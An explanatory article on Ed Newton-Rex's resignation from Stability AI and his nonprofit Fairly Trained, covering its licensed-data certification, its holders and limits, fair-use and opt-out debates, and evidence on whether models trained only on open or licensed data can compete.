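# Fairly Trained and Ed Newton-Rex's campaign for consent-based AI training

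## Who is Ed Newton-Rex, and why did he leave Stability AI?

Fairly Trained is a nonprofit that certifies generative AI models trained without using unlicensed copyrighted work. The composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded it in January 2024. Two months earlier he had resigned from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, over its view that developers may train on copyrighted work without permission.

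### What training copies

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from large numbers of existing works, called its training data. It needs many works because a model learns little from any single one. Brooks explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Stability AI, that an image model learns from billions of captioned pictures to associate recurring shapes and textures with words, such as the look of fur with "dog" and the play of light with "water". Stability trained Stable Diffusion on about two billion captioned pictures. Language models are typically trained on a trillion or more tokens (words or fragments of words), equivalent to hundreds of billions of words. The training data also needs to be varied, because a model trained only on pictures of sunsets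 may treat the sky as always orange, and one trained on the same picture too many times may produce a lookalike of it.

All of this involves copying. The dataset behind Stable Diffusion, LAION-5B, consists of web links and captions, so a developer must first download the pictures. *Fast Timing-Conditioned Latent Audio Diffusion* (Evans, Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes the equivalent steps for Stable Audio, the music generator that Newton-Rex's team built at Stability. The researchers began with 806,284 audio files, some 19,500 hours of music, sound effects and single-instrument tracks. They converted the files to a common sampling rate, cut the longer ones to 95-second clips from a random starting point, and padded the shorter ones with silence. One neural network, trained on the same recordings, compressed the clips to 1/32 of their original size. A second network then learned to recover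 the compressed clips from noise, guided by text that the researchers assembled from the files' own descriptions, such as genre, mood, tempo and instruments. The result is a set of numerical settings, 907 million of them in the second network, not an archive of recordings. But the researchers had to copy the recordings to produce it, and copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying.

### Permission and its exceptions

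The usual way to copy a work lawfully is to get a license, which is permission from the rights holder. The rights holder may be the creator or a company such as a label or publisher. Some licenses are individual contracts, while others, such as Creative Commons licenses, offer open terms to everyone. A developer without a license needs a legal exception to copy the work.

In the United States that exception is fair use, which judges apply case by case by weighing four factors from the Copyright Act:

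- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", that is, adds something new with a different purpose;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, with creative works generally getting more protection than factual ones;
- how much of the work the user copied, in relation to the whole;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

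No factor settles a case automatically. The second and third factors tend to favor rights holders because developers often copy whole works, many of them creative. Most of the argument about training therefore concerns the first and fourth factors.

Other jurisdictions have a text and data mining exception, a rule that lets people copy works for computer analysis without a license. Some confine it to research. Singapore, Japan and the European Union have such exceptions, as Brooks noted in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (2023). To use certain opt-outs under the EU's version, rights holders must state their objection in machine-readable form. Under an opt-out system like this, which UK government documents call "rights reservation", a developer may train on a work unless the rights holder has objected. An opt-in system requires the rights holder's agreement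 first. An opt-out system therefore lets developers train on the work of people who never learn that they can object.

### From Jukedeck to Stable Audio

Newton-Rex had built AI music systems before he entered this dispute. He began work on the first, Jukedeck, in 2010, and the company dates from 2012. This probably explains why his King's College London biography gives 2010 as the year it was founded, while Engadget's *AI music pioneer quits after disagreement over 'fair use' of copyrighted works* gives 2012. The original program composed by rule, with the probabilities of notes and chords written into the code. By 2017 Jukedeck used neural networks to compose, but they still produced only notes and chords, which a separate program turned into sound. Jukedeck's customers, who needed music for videos, could generate a track in about 20 seconds and buy the copyright in it for $199.

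ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought Jukedeck in 2019. Newton-Rex led ByteDance's AI music lab and then product for TikTok in Europe. He also worked at Voisey, a music app that Snap acquired, before joining Stability AI in November 2022. He became its vice president of audio. He also holds rights in his own music, much of it for choirs, which Boosey & Hawkes and Novello publish.

In the spring of 2023, Newton-Rex was optimistic about AI music generation. He said in an interview, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches text-to-music generator trained on licensed content*, that its main benefit for the music industry would be "increasing value for rights holders". An owner could lengthen a track to fit a television advertisement, change its instruments, or sell a version that adapts to a runner's pace. This forecast applies to owners who can charge for the use of their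 music, and less clearly to those whose music a developer can use without paying.

Stability launched Stable Audio on 13 September 2023, having trained it only on data from AudioSparx, a library that sells stock music and sound effects. The Decoder's *Stability AI's Stable Audio generates high-quality audio from simple text input* reported that AudioSparx supplied the files in return for a share of the product's revenue, and that musicians could receive part of that share through AudioSparx. Newton-Rex told Smith (2023), in *Stability AI's outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken*, that a developer could also pay in advance or hand over equity, but that creators must at least consent.

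The AudioSparx music was licensed, but it is less clear how far the musicians consented. The library agreed to the deal, and musicians were included unless they opted out, which all of them could do according to Stability AI's *Training data*, a page on the Stable Audio website. In December 2025 one of them, Jerry Anders, who records as Anders Manga, sued Stability and the company behind AudioSparx. He alleges that he opted out in 2025 and that they kept using his music, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025). His allegations point to a weakness in licensing by catalog, which is that a musician may have signed with a library years before anyone thought of training a model on its contents.

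### Stability's case for fair use

Stability had no such licensing deal for images. At the Senate hearing in July 2023, Senator Mazie Hirono pressed Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, on whether it paid for its data. PetaPixel's *Stability AI Boss Admits to Using 'Billions' of Images Without Consent* (2023) quotes his answer about the initial training on billions of images: "there is no arrangement in place". Stability instead let artists opt out. Brooks said it had more than 160 million opt-out requests and would honor them in upcoming training, but this did not change the models it had already released. Senator Thom Tillis then asked in writing about a public suggestion by Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, that future models would be fully licensed. In reply, Brooks pointed to other measures, including opt-outs and watermarks, and said the company was exploring new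 ways to "incentivize creators".

Stability AI's legal case starts from the rule that copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas or facts within it. Brooks, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, argued that a model learns only the unprotectable part, "much like a student visiting a library to learn how to read". On this account, a properly trained model does not store the works or stitch pieces of them together. As evidence, Brooks noted that an AI-generated Pentagon may have six or seven sides, which would be odd if the system looked up photographs of the building. The argument is limited to properly trained models because Stability acknowledges that an overfitted one can produce lookalikes.

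Brooks also argued that people use the models to make new works under their own direction, and for tasks far from the market for pictures, such as finding software bugs or developing medical diagnostics. In Stability's view, training is therefore transformative and serves copyright's constitutional purpose of promoting "the progress of science and useful arts". Brooks added that the technology would probably not exist without this freedom to learn, and credited fair use with part of the American lead in AI. He said smartphones had not destroyed photography, and he expected AI likewise to bring creators new demand and new markets.

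Most of this bears on the first factor, where a recent Supreme Court decision made Stability's argument more difficult. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, decided in May 2023, the Court held that new meaning does not by itself make a use fair when the new work serves much the same commercial purpose as the old. When Tillis asked how that decision affected the argument, Brooks only referred back to the earlier testimony. Stability had less of an argument on the fourth factor. Even if training "does not interfere with the use and enjoyment of the original works", an illustrator may still lose commissions to the trained model. The comparison with smartphones is a prediction that this will not happen on balance.

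Stable Audio, which was trained on a single licensed library, casts doubt on the claim that AI developers need to train on unlicensed work. Evans and colleagues ranked it among the best systems on two public benchmarks, though they were testing their own product. This is decent evidence that a developer can license enough data to build a good music generator. The result does not carry over easily to language models, because no single seller has a trillion tokens of varied text to license.

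### The resignation

The disagreement became public during a U.S. Copyright Office consultation. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), the Office's notice of 30 August, invited comments on whether AI called for new law or regulation, including whether copyright owners should have to consent to training or should merely be able to opt out. SIIA (2023), a trade association of software and information companies, answered that the courts would decide whether consent was necessary. Stability was firmer, stating on the first page of its submission that AI development was "an acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" protected by fair use.

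The Copyright Office published the submissions in early November. On 15 November, according to Complete Music Update's *Stability AI's VP Of Audio resigns* (2023), Newton-Rex announced on X that he had left. He wrote in an open letter that he had tried and failed to change the prevailing opinion inside the company. He described many of his former colleagues as thoughtful on the subject and noted that most large AI companies took the same position as Stability AI.

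A court deciding whether copying is fair use must consider, among other things, its effect on "the potential market for or value of the copyrighted work". Newton-Rex argued that people can use today's models to make works that compete with the ones in the training data, so he did not see how training such models could be fair use.

This legal argument is incomplete. It relies on one of the four fair use factors and doesn't discuss whether a transformative purpose might outweigh the harm. It also leaves open what kind of competition counts. A new love song competes with every older one, for example, yet nobody needs a license to write it. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes the critical issue as whether models serve a distinct purpose or substitute for the works by making their protected expression accessible. Newton-Rex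 meant a broader kind of substitution, in which the output can take a work's place in the market without resembling it. The plain wording of the factor supported him, since it refers to the market and not to resemblance. Judges have since disagreed about AI training. According to Baker Donelson's *Copyright Law in 2025*, the first to rule squarely on it found for a developer that had used lawfully acquired books.

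The letter's second argument does not depend on how the courts rule. Fair use "wasn't designed with generative AI in mind", Newton-Rex wrote, so he set it aside and called the practice wrong. He objected that companies worth billions of dollars were taking creators' work without permission and using it to build products that could replace them, in a society that had arranged for creators to live by copyright. He expanded on this in an interview for the BBC's *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*, saying that plenty of people create "often for literally no money" in the hope that the copyright will be worth something one day. His moral complaint is that people made their work relying on one set of expectations, and companies then put it to a use that nobody had foreseen. A defender of Stability could reply that copyright in the United States has always been limited by fair use,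 so creators never had a right to more. That reply works only if fair use does cover training, which is for the courts to decide.

Newton-Rex had worked on generative AI for 13 years and expected many benefits from it, but he could support only the kind "that doesn't exploit creators by training models" on their work without permission. He told Smith that he did not think the companies were acting out of malice. In his view, they believed they were building tools that would help people, and this affected how they weighed the law. Mostaque replied on X that fair use "supports creative development" and linked to Stability AI's submission.

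Stability has kept both policies. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks* reported in May 2026 that Stable Audio 3.0 uses the AudioSparx files and Creative Commons recordings, and that the company had agreed with Universal Music and Warner Music in late 2025 to develop tools with licensed music. In October 2026, Stability asked a California federal court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 photographs of cars, arguing that training a general-purpose image model on them was fair use as a matter of law. The court had not ruled when PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarized the motion, and the hearing is due in January 2027.

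Customers could not tell from Stability AI's name alone which of its models were trained on licensed data. In Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex described the same problem in general terms, saying that the developers of an audio system might seek licenses while colleagues working on a language model might not. Fairly Trained, which launched on 17 January 2024 (Berg, *Nonprofit Launches Certification For Non-Infringing AI Models*, 2024), was his attempt to let outsiders tell the difference.

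## What does a Fairly Trained certificate require, and who holds one?

Fairly Trained offers one certificate, the Licensed Model (L) certification. A company can apply for its whole organization or for a single model, and the model may generate any kind of output. Developers who rely on fair use or a similar exception do not qualify, because Fairly Trained takes that as a sign that the rights holders have not consented.

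### The rules

Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, all of the training data must fall into one of four categories:

- material supplied for training under a contract with someone who has the right to supply it;
- material under an open license that suits the intended use;
- material in the public domain worldwide;
- material that the developer fully owns.

The second category leaves room for judgment about sources such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the contributors and release adapted versions on the same terms. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, counted that license as open and included Wikipedia in their training dataset. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, left Wikipedia out of theirs because a developer cannot credit the particular articles behind a particular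 output. When they asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, it told them that a general notice to customers would not be enough. Fairly Trained's published rules do not settle which group is right.

The same four categories apply to any outside model that the developer uses, and to any model that generates synthetic data (training data that another AI model produced). Otherwise a developer could benefit indirectly from scraped work. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a system whose last stage of training used only articles with licenses that permit commercial use and adaptation. But the system started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a general language model whose open license covers the finished model, not the text it was trained on. The system would not earn a certificate unless Qwen3-4B-Base also met the standard.

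Developers must also have a robust process for checking the rights of whoever supplies their data. This guards against what Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a work under a license they had no right to grant. Developers must also keep records of the data they used in each training run.

An applicant fills in a short online form, then sends a written submission and pays a fee. Fairly Trained reviews the submission and may ask for more information. A successful applicant pays an annual fee, and Fairly Trained reevaluates the certification every year. It expects holders to report any change that would disqualify them, and it rescinds the certificate if such a change occurs. It can also withdraw a certificate without a refund if it learns something that would have changed its decision.

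| Applicant's annual revenue | Submission fee | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $150 | $500 |
| Under $500,000 | $150 | $1,000 |
| Under $5 million | $250 | $2,000 |
| Under $10 million | $350 | $4,000 |
| Over $10 million | $500 | $6,000 |

The lowest and highest annual fees match those in SiliconANGLE's launch report, *New nonprofit to certify AI models that only use copyrighted training data* (2024). A company with $10 million in revenue would pay less than 0.1% of that in the first year, so cost is unlikely to be keeping large developers away.

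### Certifying part of a product

Many AI products combine several models with different training data. An image generator, for example, may have three: a text encoder that turns the user's prompt into numbers, a U-Net that uses those numbers to remove noise step by step until a compressed picture is left, and an autoencoder that expands this into the full-size image.

Suppose the maker trained the U-Net and the autoencoder on licensed pictures but used a text encoder that another company had trained on scraped pictures and captions. The product as a whole cannot be certified, but the maker can still apply for the U-Net and the autoencoder separately. Fairly Trained already allowed this before the summer of 2024, when its *Updating our individual model certification* introduced a separate badge for such cases and a duty to tell users which parts are certified and which are not. The maker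 may therefore say that its U-Net and autoencoder are certified, but not that its image generator is.

This is more informative than refusing a certificate altogether, but users can understand it only if they know what a text encoder does. The uncertified encoder affects every picture because the U-Net works from its output. The announcement does not explain how the rule on outside models applies to a component that depends on another in this way.

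### Who holds it

Nine companies had the certificate at launch. Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* added five more certifications in March 2024, including the first for a language model, KL3M, and the first for a company offering speech models, Voicemod. Jen, a music generator, and Kits AI, which makes voice and instrument models, were the first to receive the badge for individual models.

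| Announced | Holders | Missing from the December 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Beatoven.ai, Boomy, BRIA AI, Endel, LifeScore, Rightsify, Somms.ai, Soundful, Tuney | BRIA AI |
| March 2024 | Frostbite Orckings, Infinite Album, KL3M, Lemonaide, Voicemod | None |
| Summer 2024 (individual models) | Jen, Kits AI | Jen, Kits AI |

In December 2025, Fairly Trained's website listed 13 certified companies and models, all of them certified by March 2024. Eleven work in music or soundscapes. Fairly Trained described the 13 as those certified "so far", but the list omits three earlier holders without explanation. Their absence does not show that they failed a review. One of the three is BRIA AI, the only image generator that had been certified, so the list no longer includes one.

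Newton-Rex told Scientific American in early 2024 that he had approached small companies first because they could move faster, and that many of the largest developers could not have qualified anyway. The dominance of music among certified companies probably also reflects how that industry holds its rights, since one library can supply enough recordings to train a music generator, as AudioSparx did for Stable Audio.

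At launch, Fairly Trained said that later certifications would address finer questions such as opt-in versus opt-out. None has appeared on its website, and in October 2026 Fairly Trained still described the L certification as its first and said it planned to add more. A customer therefore cannot tell from the certificate whether a library asked each musician or included everyone who did not object.

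### Advisers and supporters

Fairly Trained has four advisers: Tom Gruber, a co-founder of Siri; Elizabeth Moody, a lawyer who chairs the new media practice at Granderson Des Rochers; Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers; and the composer Max Richter. Gruber also co-founded LifeScore, one of the first nine companies certified. The launch announcement mentioned only Siri, although Fairly Trained's website now lists both companies. The announcement described the advisers' role as helping to develop the certifications, and there is no evidence that Gruber had a say in LifeScore's application. Still, because Fairly Trained relies on its reputation as a certifier, it would benefit from stating that advisers take no part in such decisions.

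The first supporters were Universal Music Group, the music company Concord, the sound library Pro Sound Effects, the Association of Independent Music Publishers and Pallante's association. The Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA joined in March 2024, along with groups representing music managers and visual artists. NAVA, the Society of Composers & Lyricists and the Artists Rights Society followed that summer. These organizations mostly represent people and companies that own or create works, and many would gain if licensing became the norm. Their support shows that rights holders find the standard useful, but it isn't evidence that AI developers do.

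### What the certificate can and cannot establish

Fairly Trained reviews written answers about training data and internal processes. It does not inspect the systems or rule on whether a model's output infringes copyright. Some press coverage made the certificate sound stronger than it is. VentureBeat's *The first Fairly Trained AI large language model is here* (2024) called Fairly Trained an "independent auditing company", and Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* reported that it had certified products as free of copyright infringement.

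Newton-Rex acknowledged to Scientific American that "a lot of this is trust-based right now", but he thought this was adequate for the time being because companies that train without licenses are fairly open about it. That reasoning is sound for large developers that publicly claim fair use, since they would have to contradict themselves to apply. It is weaker for a small company that has said nothing in public and wants the badge to win customers, because its incentive to give misleading answers grows as the badge becomes more valuable.

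Honest applicants can also be wrong about whether their data is licensed. Kandpal and colleagues excluded several well-known datasets because they could not be confident about the licenses, and warned that some unlicensed material may still have slipped into their own dataset. Bommarito and colleagues allege that Common Corpus, a rival dataset advertised as uncopyrighted or permissively licensed, contains a significant amount of restricted material. They have an interest in saying so, but the dispute shows that such claims are hard to verify even when anyone can download the data, and harder when a reviewer sees only a written description.

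Fairly Trained also accepts a license from a record label or stock image library as consent, without checking whether each creator agreed. The organization says that creators disagree about what consent should involve, and that it does not see the L certification as the end of that debate. It wanted first to reward companies that license data at all, rather than scrape it and claim fair use. This makes sense as a first step, but the certificate shows only that whoever controls the rights consented, and the person who made the work may not have.

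Open licenses raise a similar problem. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose one did not necessarily have AI training in mind, although most such licenses cover media and formats not yet invented. Public records can be even further from consent. Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission provide about 72% of the estimated tokens in the dataset that Bommarito and colleagues published a year after KL3M was certified. The researchers argue that securities law and the filing system's terms give the public sufficient rights to use the filings. They may well be right, but a company that files a report because the law requires it has not agreed to AI training in any ordinary sense.

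Fairly Trained also doesn't check whether creators get paid or credited. It argues that payment and credit follow from consent, because a rights holder who can refuse can also set conditions. This argument works best for rights holders with bargaining power. When a photo library negotiates for thousands of photographers, the library sets the conditions, and the photographers get whatever their existing contracts give them. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), which is about journalism, warns that the prices and intermediaries' cuts now being agreed will be hard to change later. If that also holds for music and pictures, a certificate that ignores payment could help make poor terms normal.

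### Can developers build capable models this way?

In early 2024, Newton-Rex knew of no language model that could qualify for his certificate, but KL3M qualified that March. Fairly Trained presented this as evidence that there is "no fundamental reason" why language model developers cannot respect creators' rights. OpenAI, by contrast, told the UK House of Lords that it would be "impossible" to train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

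273 Ventures, a legal technology startup, trained KL3M on about 350 billion tokens, mainly from US government documents and old legal filings. The first two versions had 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the numerical settings that a model adjusts as it learns, and a later version had 3.7 billion. The nonprofit ALEA Institute now maintains KL3M. Its *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* reports the perplexity of the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. This version scored 2.0 on legal text, 9.6 on news and 18.3 on Wikipedia.

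According to VentureBeat, 273 Ventures' own tests put KL3M ahead of ten other small models on legal text and Wikipedia. Several law firms were already using it. But its makers did not train it to follow instructions, and ALEA recommends it mainly as a base for further training. KL3M shows that a useful specialist model can qualify for certification, but it does not contradict OpenAI's claim, which was about the leading models.

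Better evidence came in 2025 from the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, computer code, parliamentary debates and Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues compared its quality with that of other datasets by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each and giving them seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile averaged 40.8. It scored higher than those trained on three earlier open collections, including KL3M's data (36.2) and Common Corpus (37.6), but lower than one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of unlicensed web pages (43.7).

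They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with seven billion parameters each. The scores below are averages over eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Model | Training tokens | Only open data? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 trillion | Yes | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | No | 53.4 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 trillion | Yes | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | No | 55.8 |
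| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | No | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | No | 71.3 |

With the same amount of training, using open data lowered average performance little or not at all. But Comma was much better than LLaMA at coding and worse on tests of everyday common sense, probably because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, hobby sites and the like. The comparison models were also old by 2025. Qwen3, a newer model of similar size, performed far better after training on at least 18 times as many tokens.

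More training would not simply close that gap, because the open text runs out. Filtering reduced the Common Pile to under two terabytes, so the researchers repeated many sources six times to reach one trillion tokens. They reached two trillion by running through the whole mixture twice, and some sources as many as 16 times. They expect that a mixture designed for the longer run could produce better results.

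The shortage is worse outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp et al., 2025) contains 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, less than a sixth of what the smaller Comma run used. *Common Corpus* (2025) covers many languages, but a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on it chose the right ending for short English stories 62% of the time, compared with 70% for Google's slightly smaller Gemma 3 and 50% for random guessing.

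Comma might not qualify for the L certification either. Its training data includes transcripts that the researchers made from more than a million openly licensed YouTube videos using Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. If Fairly Trained counts transcripts as synthetic data, Whisper would have to meet the same rules.

The copyright scholar Matthew Sag (2025) argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that licenses cannot supply what open text lacks for training leading language models. Any single book or post adds almost nothing to such a model, so negotiating for it costs more than it is worth. Developers can therefore deal only with large rights holders, which do not own enough text. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3, and even then the text would not be varied enough.

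Sag also rejects collective licensing, in which one body collects fees and distributes them to its members. This works for music because someone can count how often a song is played. Nobody can reliably trace which works influenced an AI model's answer, so the body would have to divide the money among everyone who ever posted anything online, and most shares would be smaller than the cost of paying them out. He also thinks the success of small or specialized models on licensed data doesn't show whether licensing could support the leading ones.

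The newspaper comparison is a little unfair, since no one proposes to train a model on a single newspaper. Sag's figure implies that the Times produces about 47 million tokens a year. A thousand papers of that size, each with a hundred-year archive, would have about 4.7 trillion tokens, more than twice the training data of the larger Comma model but less than a third of Llama 3's. Willison, in *Inkling*, describes a 2026 model trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, some of which may be protected by intellectual property rights. Sag's argument about the quantity of data therefore holds up well.

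It is less decisive about what developers could afford to license. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, argues that developers can license publishers' works through the market, and accuses them of putting speed ahead of copyright compliance. The two claims are compatible because publishers' works are only a small part of the web. Sag accepts that some licensed collections are worth paying for, and that the difficulty of licensing everything does not settle whether training without permission is fair.

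The supply of open text is also growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. Bommarito and colleagues suggest combining such text with selected licensed works to build high-performing models. Neither they nor Kandpal and colleagues tested that combination, so the results so far show only what developers can do with free material.

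## What does Newton-Rex want copyright law to require, and do his arguments hold?

Fairly Trained's standard is voluntary. Newton-Rex wants the law to impose similar rules on every company that trains generative AI commercially, whatever its size:

- Developers would need a license for each copyrighted work they train on, so training would be opt-in. Researchers could keep an exception for non-commercial work, but commercial developers could not use the resulting data or models.
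- Developers would publish all their sources of training data, including datasets, licensing partners, and the web addresses they visited and when.
- The same rules would cover any model that generates synthetic data, as Fairly Trained's rules do.
- Nobody would own copyright in a work made simply by prompting a model.

Newton-Rex sees little reason to keep sources secret, because developers use much the same raw data and compete on how they filter and prepare it. But to know which pages a developer trained on, rights holders would need a list of what it actually used, which would also reveal to competitors what it had filtered out. If the developer instead listed every address it visited, its filtering would stay private, but rights holders could not tell which of those pages it had used.

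### UK law and the Berne Convention

Newton-Rex thinks UK law already requires licenses. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copying for text and data analysis only if the research is non-commercial. The law firm Clifford Chance reads the section the same way. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, Stability said the training had taken place outside the UK, and did not argue that the section permitted it.

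Getty dropped that claim during the 2025 trial for lack of evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. The High Court then rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, though the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. The case therefore did not test Newton-Rex's reading of section 29A. But under the ruling, a developer can train a model in a country with looser rules and then offer it in Britain, which limits the practical reach of UK law.

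This problem is central to the opposing case. In *Rebooting Copyright* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, supported a copyright exception with opt-outs. It argued that strict licensing rules would be hard to enforce against developers abroad and could push AI work out of the UK without protecting British creators. Like Stability AI, it also compared training to human learning.

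Newton-Rex answers such arguments by saying that the UK should lead by example and can instead support AI through data centers, education, grants and visas. He has also said that no important scientific discovery had come from AI trained on creative work. That was a reasonable point in early 2025, but general-purpose models trained partly on books have since produced major results in mathematics. He can still argue that developers should pay for the books, but he can no longer claim that science would lose nothing if developers couldn't get them.

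Newton-Rex also believes that a broad exception would breach the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The convention lets countries permit copying only in certain special cases, and only if the copying does not conflict with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. He argues that training fails these conditions because the resulting models compete with authors. His argument depends on whether "normal exploitation" includes protection from new works that copy nothing recognizable. His reading is plausible but far from settled, since Japan, Singapore and the EU's member states all belong to the convention and allow some commercial data mining without a license.

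### The case against opt-outs

Many governments and companies see opt-outs as a compromise. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex (2024) raised ten objections about control, take-up, the burden on creators, and delay.

Rights holders can attach an opt-out either to a web address or to the work itself. A website's robots.txt file, for example, lists which parts of the site crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. A photographer can use it to block crawlers from their own site, but not from a client's site that shows the same photograph. Metadata attached to the photograph goes wherever the file goes, but X strips it from uploaded images, and plain text cannot carry it.

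Newton-Rex calls the copies that escape in this way downstream copies. If a choir buys a composer's sheet music and records it, and a radio station broadcasts the recording, the composer has no practical way to opt the recording out. A central register of opted-out works would not solve this, because recognition software cannot reliably find a composition inside a new recording, or an article inside a screenshot. Smart glasses make the problem worse, since they can record works without visiting a web address or preserving metadata.

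This is his strongest objection, but downstream copies would be just as hard to recognize under an opt-in system. A developer that licensed the radio station's archive might still train on music that the station had no right to license. An opt-in system would, however, require the developer to establish that it had permission, whereas an opt-out system leaves the composer to find the copy.

He also overstated sites' lack of control when he claimed they could not refuse training without disappearing from AI-powered search. Google had offered a separate control for training its Gemini models since 2023, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI used different crawlers for training and search. He was right about Google's AI summaries, which relied on the same crawler as its ordinary search results.

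He also objected that new crawlers appear faster than rights holders can block them. This became easier to manage in July 2025, when Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a way to charge crawlers for access. The system is now closer to opt-in for those customers' sites, but the blocking doesn't protect copies of their work elsewhere.

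### Do people fail to opt out because they don't know they can?

Few people use opt-outs. When AudioSparx let its members opt out of the Stability AI deal, only 10% did. Yet 95% of the 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in an Australian and New Zealand poll said developers must ask permission, and 93% wanted payment. A UK poll of visual artists produced similar results. Newton-Rex says the gap exists because people do not realize they can opt out.

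AudioSparx is a poor example of this because its members were offered a share of revenue, which gave anyone who wanted to be paid for training a reason to stay in. In the UK poll by DACS, an artists' royalty society, 84% of 1,000 artists said they would join a scheme that paid them when AI used their work. If musicians feel the same way, many of the 90% who stayed in may have been happy with the deal. The polls also came from organizations that collect royalties, whose members may be more attached to licensing than other creators.

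There is better evidence that some people do not know about opt-outs. Instructors on the teaching site Udemy complained that they had heard about its opt-out only after the deadline. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed professional artists and found that about 60% had never heard of robots.txt. This directly supports Newton-Rex's explanation, at least for robots.txt, the most common kind of opt-out.

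Newton-Rex also uses Cloudflare's figures from July 2024 to argue that opt-outs favor large rights holders. The last column divides the share of sites that blocked AI crawlers by the share that AI crawlers visited.

| Most-visited sites on Cloudflare | Visited by AI crawlers | Blocking AI crawlers | Blocking as a share of visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Top 100 | 63% | 16% | 25% |
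| Top 1,000 | 53% | 8.8% | 17% |
| Top 10,000 | 48% | 8.9% | 19% |
| Top 100,000 | 45% | 6.4% | 14% |
| Top 1 million | 39% | 3.0% | 8% |

Smaller sites have less reason to block crawlers because crawlers visit fewer of them, but the last column suggests that this explains only part of the difference. The figures also describe websites, not creators. A small shop may want AI systems to read its pages, while the owner of a large news site is more likely to have content to protect and a lawyer to help protect it.

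The burden on individuals is easier to see. Newton-Rex lists more than a dozen places where his music and writing have appeared, including MySpace, Spotify, newspapers and two music publishers. He would have to deal with each one separately and repeat the process for everything new he publishes. Unlike a publisher, most composers can't assign staff to this.

Even a successful opt-out takes time to have any effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, released it in March 2023 and still offered it in November 2024. A writer who opted out after training ended could do nothing about that version, and nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Developers may also keep using synthetic data from older models. Newton-Rex says that if the UK adopted opt-outs, developers should immediately retire any model trained on opted-out work. He accepts that this would require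 a huge amount of retraining and sees that as another reason to ask permission first.

In a shorter version of *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex accepts that opt-outs can make sense for organ donation, pension contributions and marketing email. People in those cases may lose nothing by staying in, or may get a clear chance to leave. He argues that AI training is different because it harms the people who fail to opt out by improving a product that competes with them.

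### Does generative AI compete with the work it learns from?

Newton-Rex considers this self-evident, but he also cites evidence from freelance work. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied more than a million job posts on a large freelancing platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They compared work that AI could easily do with work that depended more on manual skills, before and after the tools appeared. After ChatGPT's release, posts for writing jobs fell by about 30% relative to the comparison group, and posts for software development fell by about 20%. Image generators reduced posts for graphic design and 3D modeling by about 17%.

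The comparison group makes this fairly good evidence that AI replaced some paid work, since a general slump in freelancing would have affected both groups. But the evidence covers only one platform and the first months of the technology. It is also weak evidence about musicians, because the researchers put audio services in the comparison group.

Workers with regular jobs seem to have been better protected at first. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours through 2024 in 11 exposed occupations, including journalism. Freelance commissions are easier to cut than salaried jobs, so the two results are compatible. Both results predate much more capable models.

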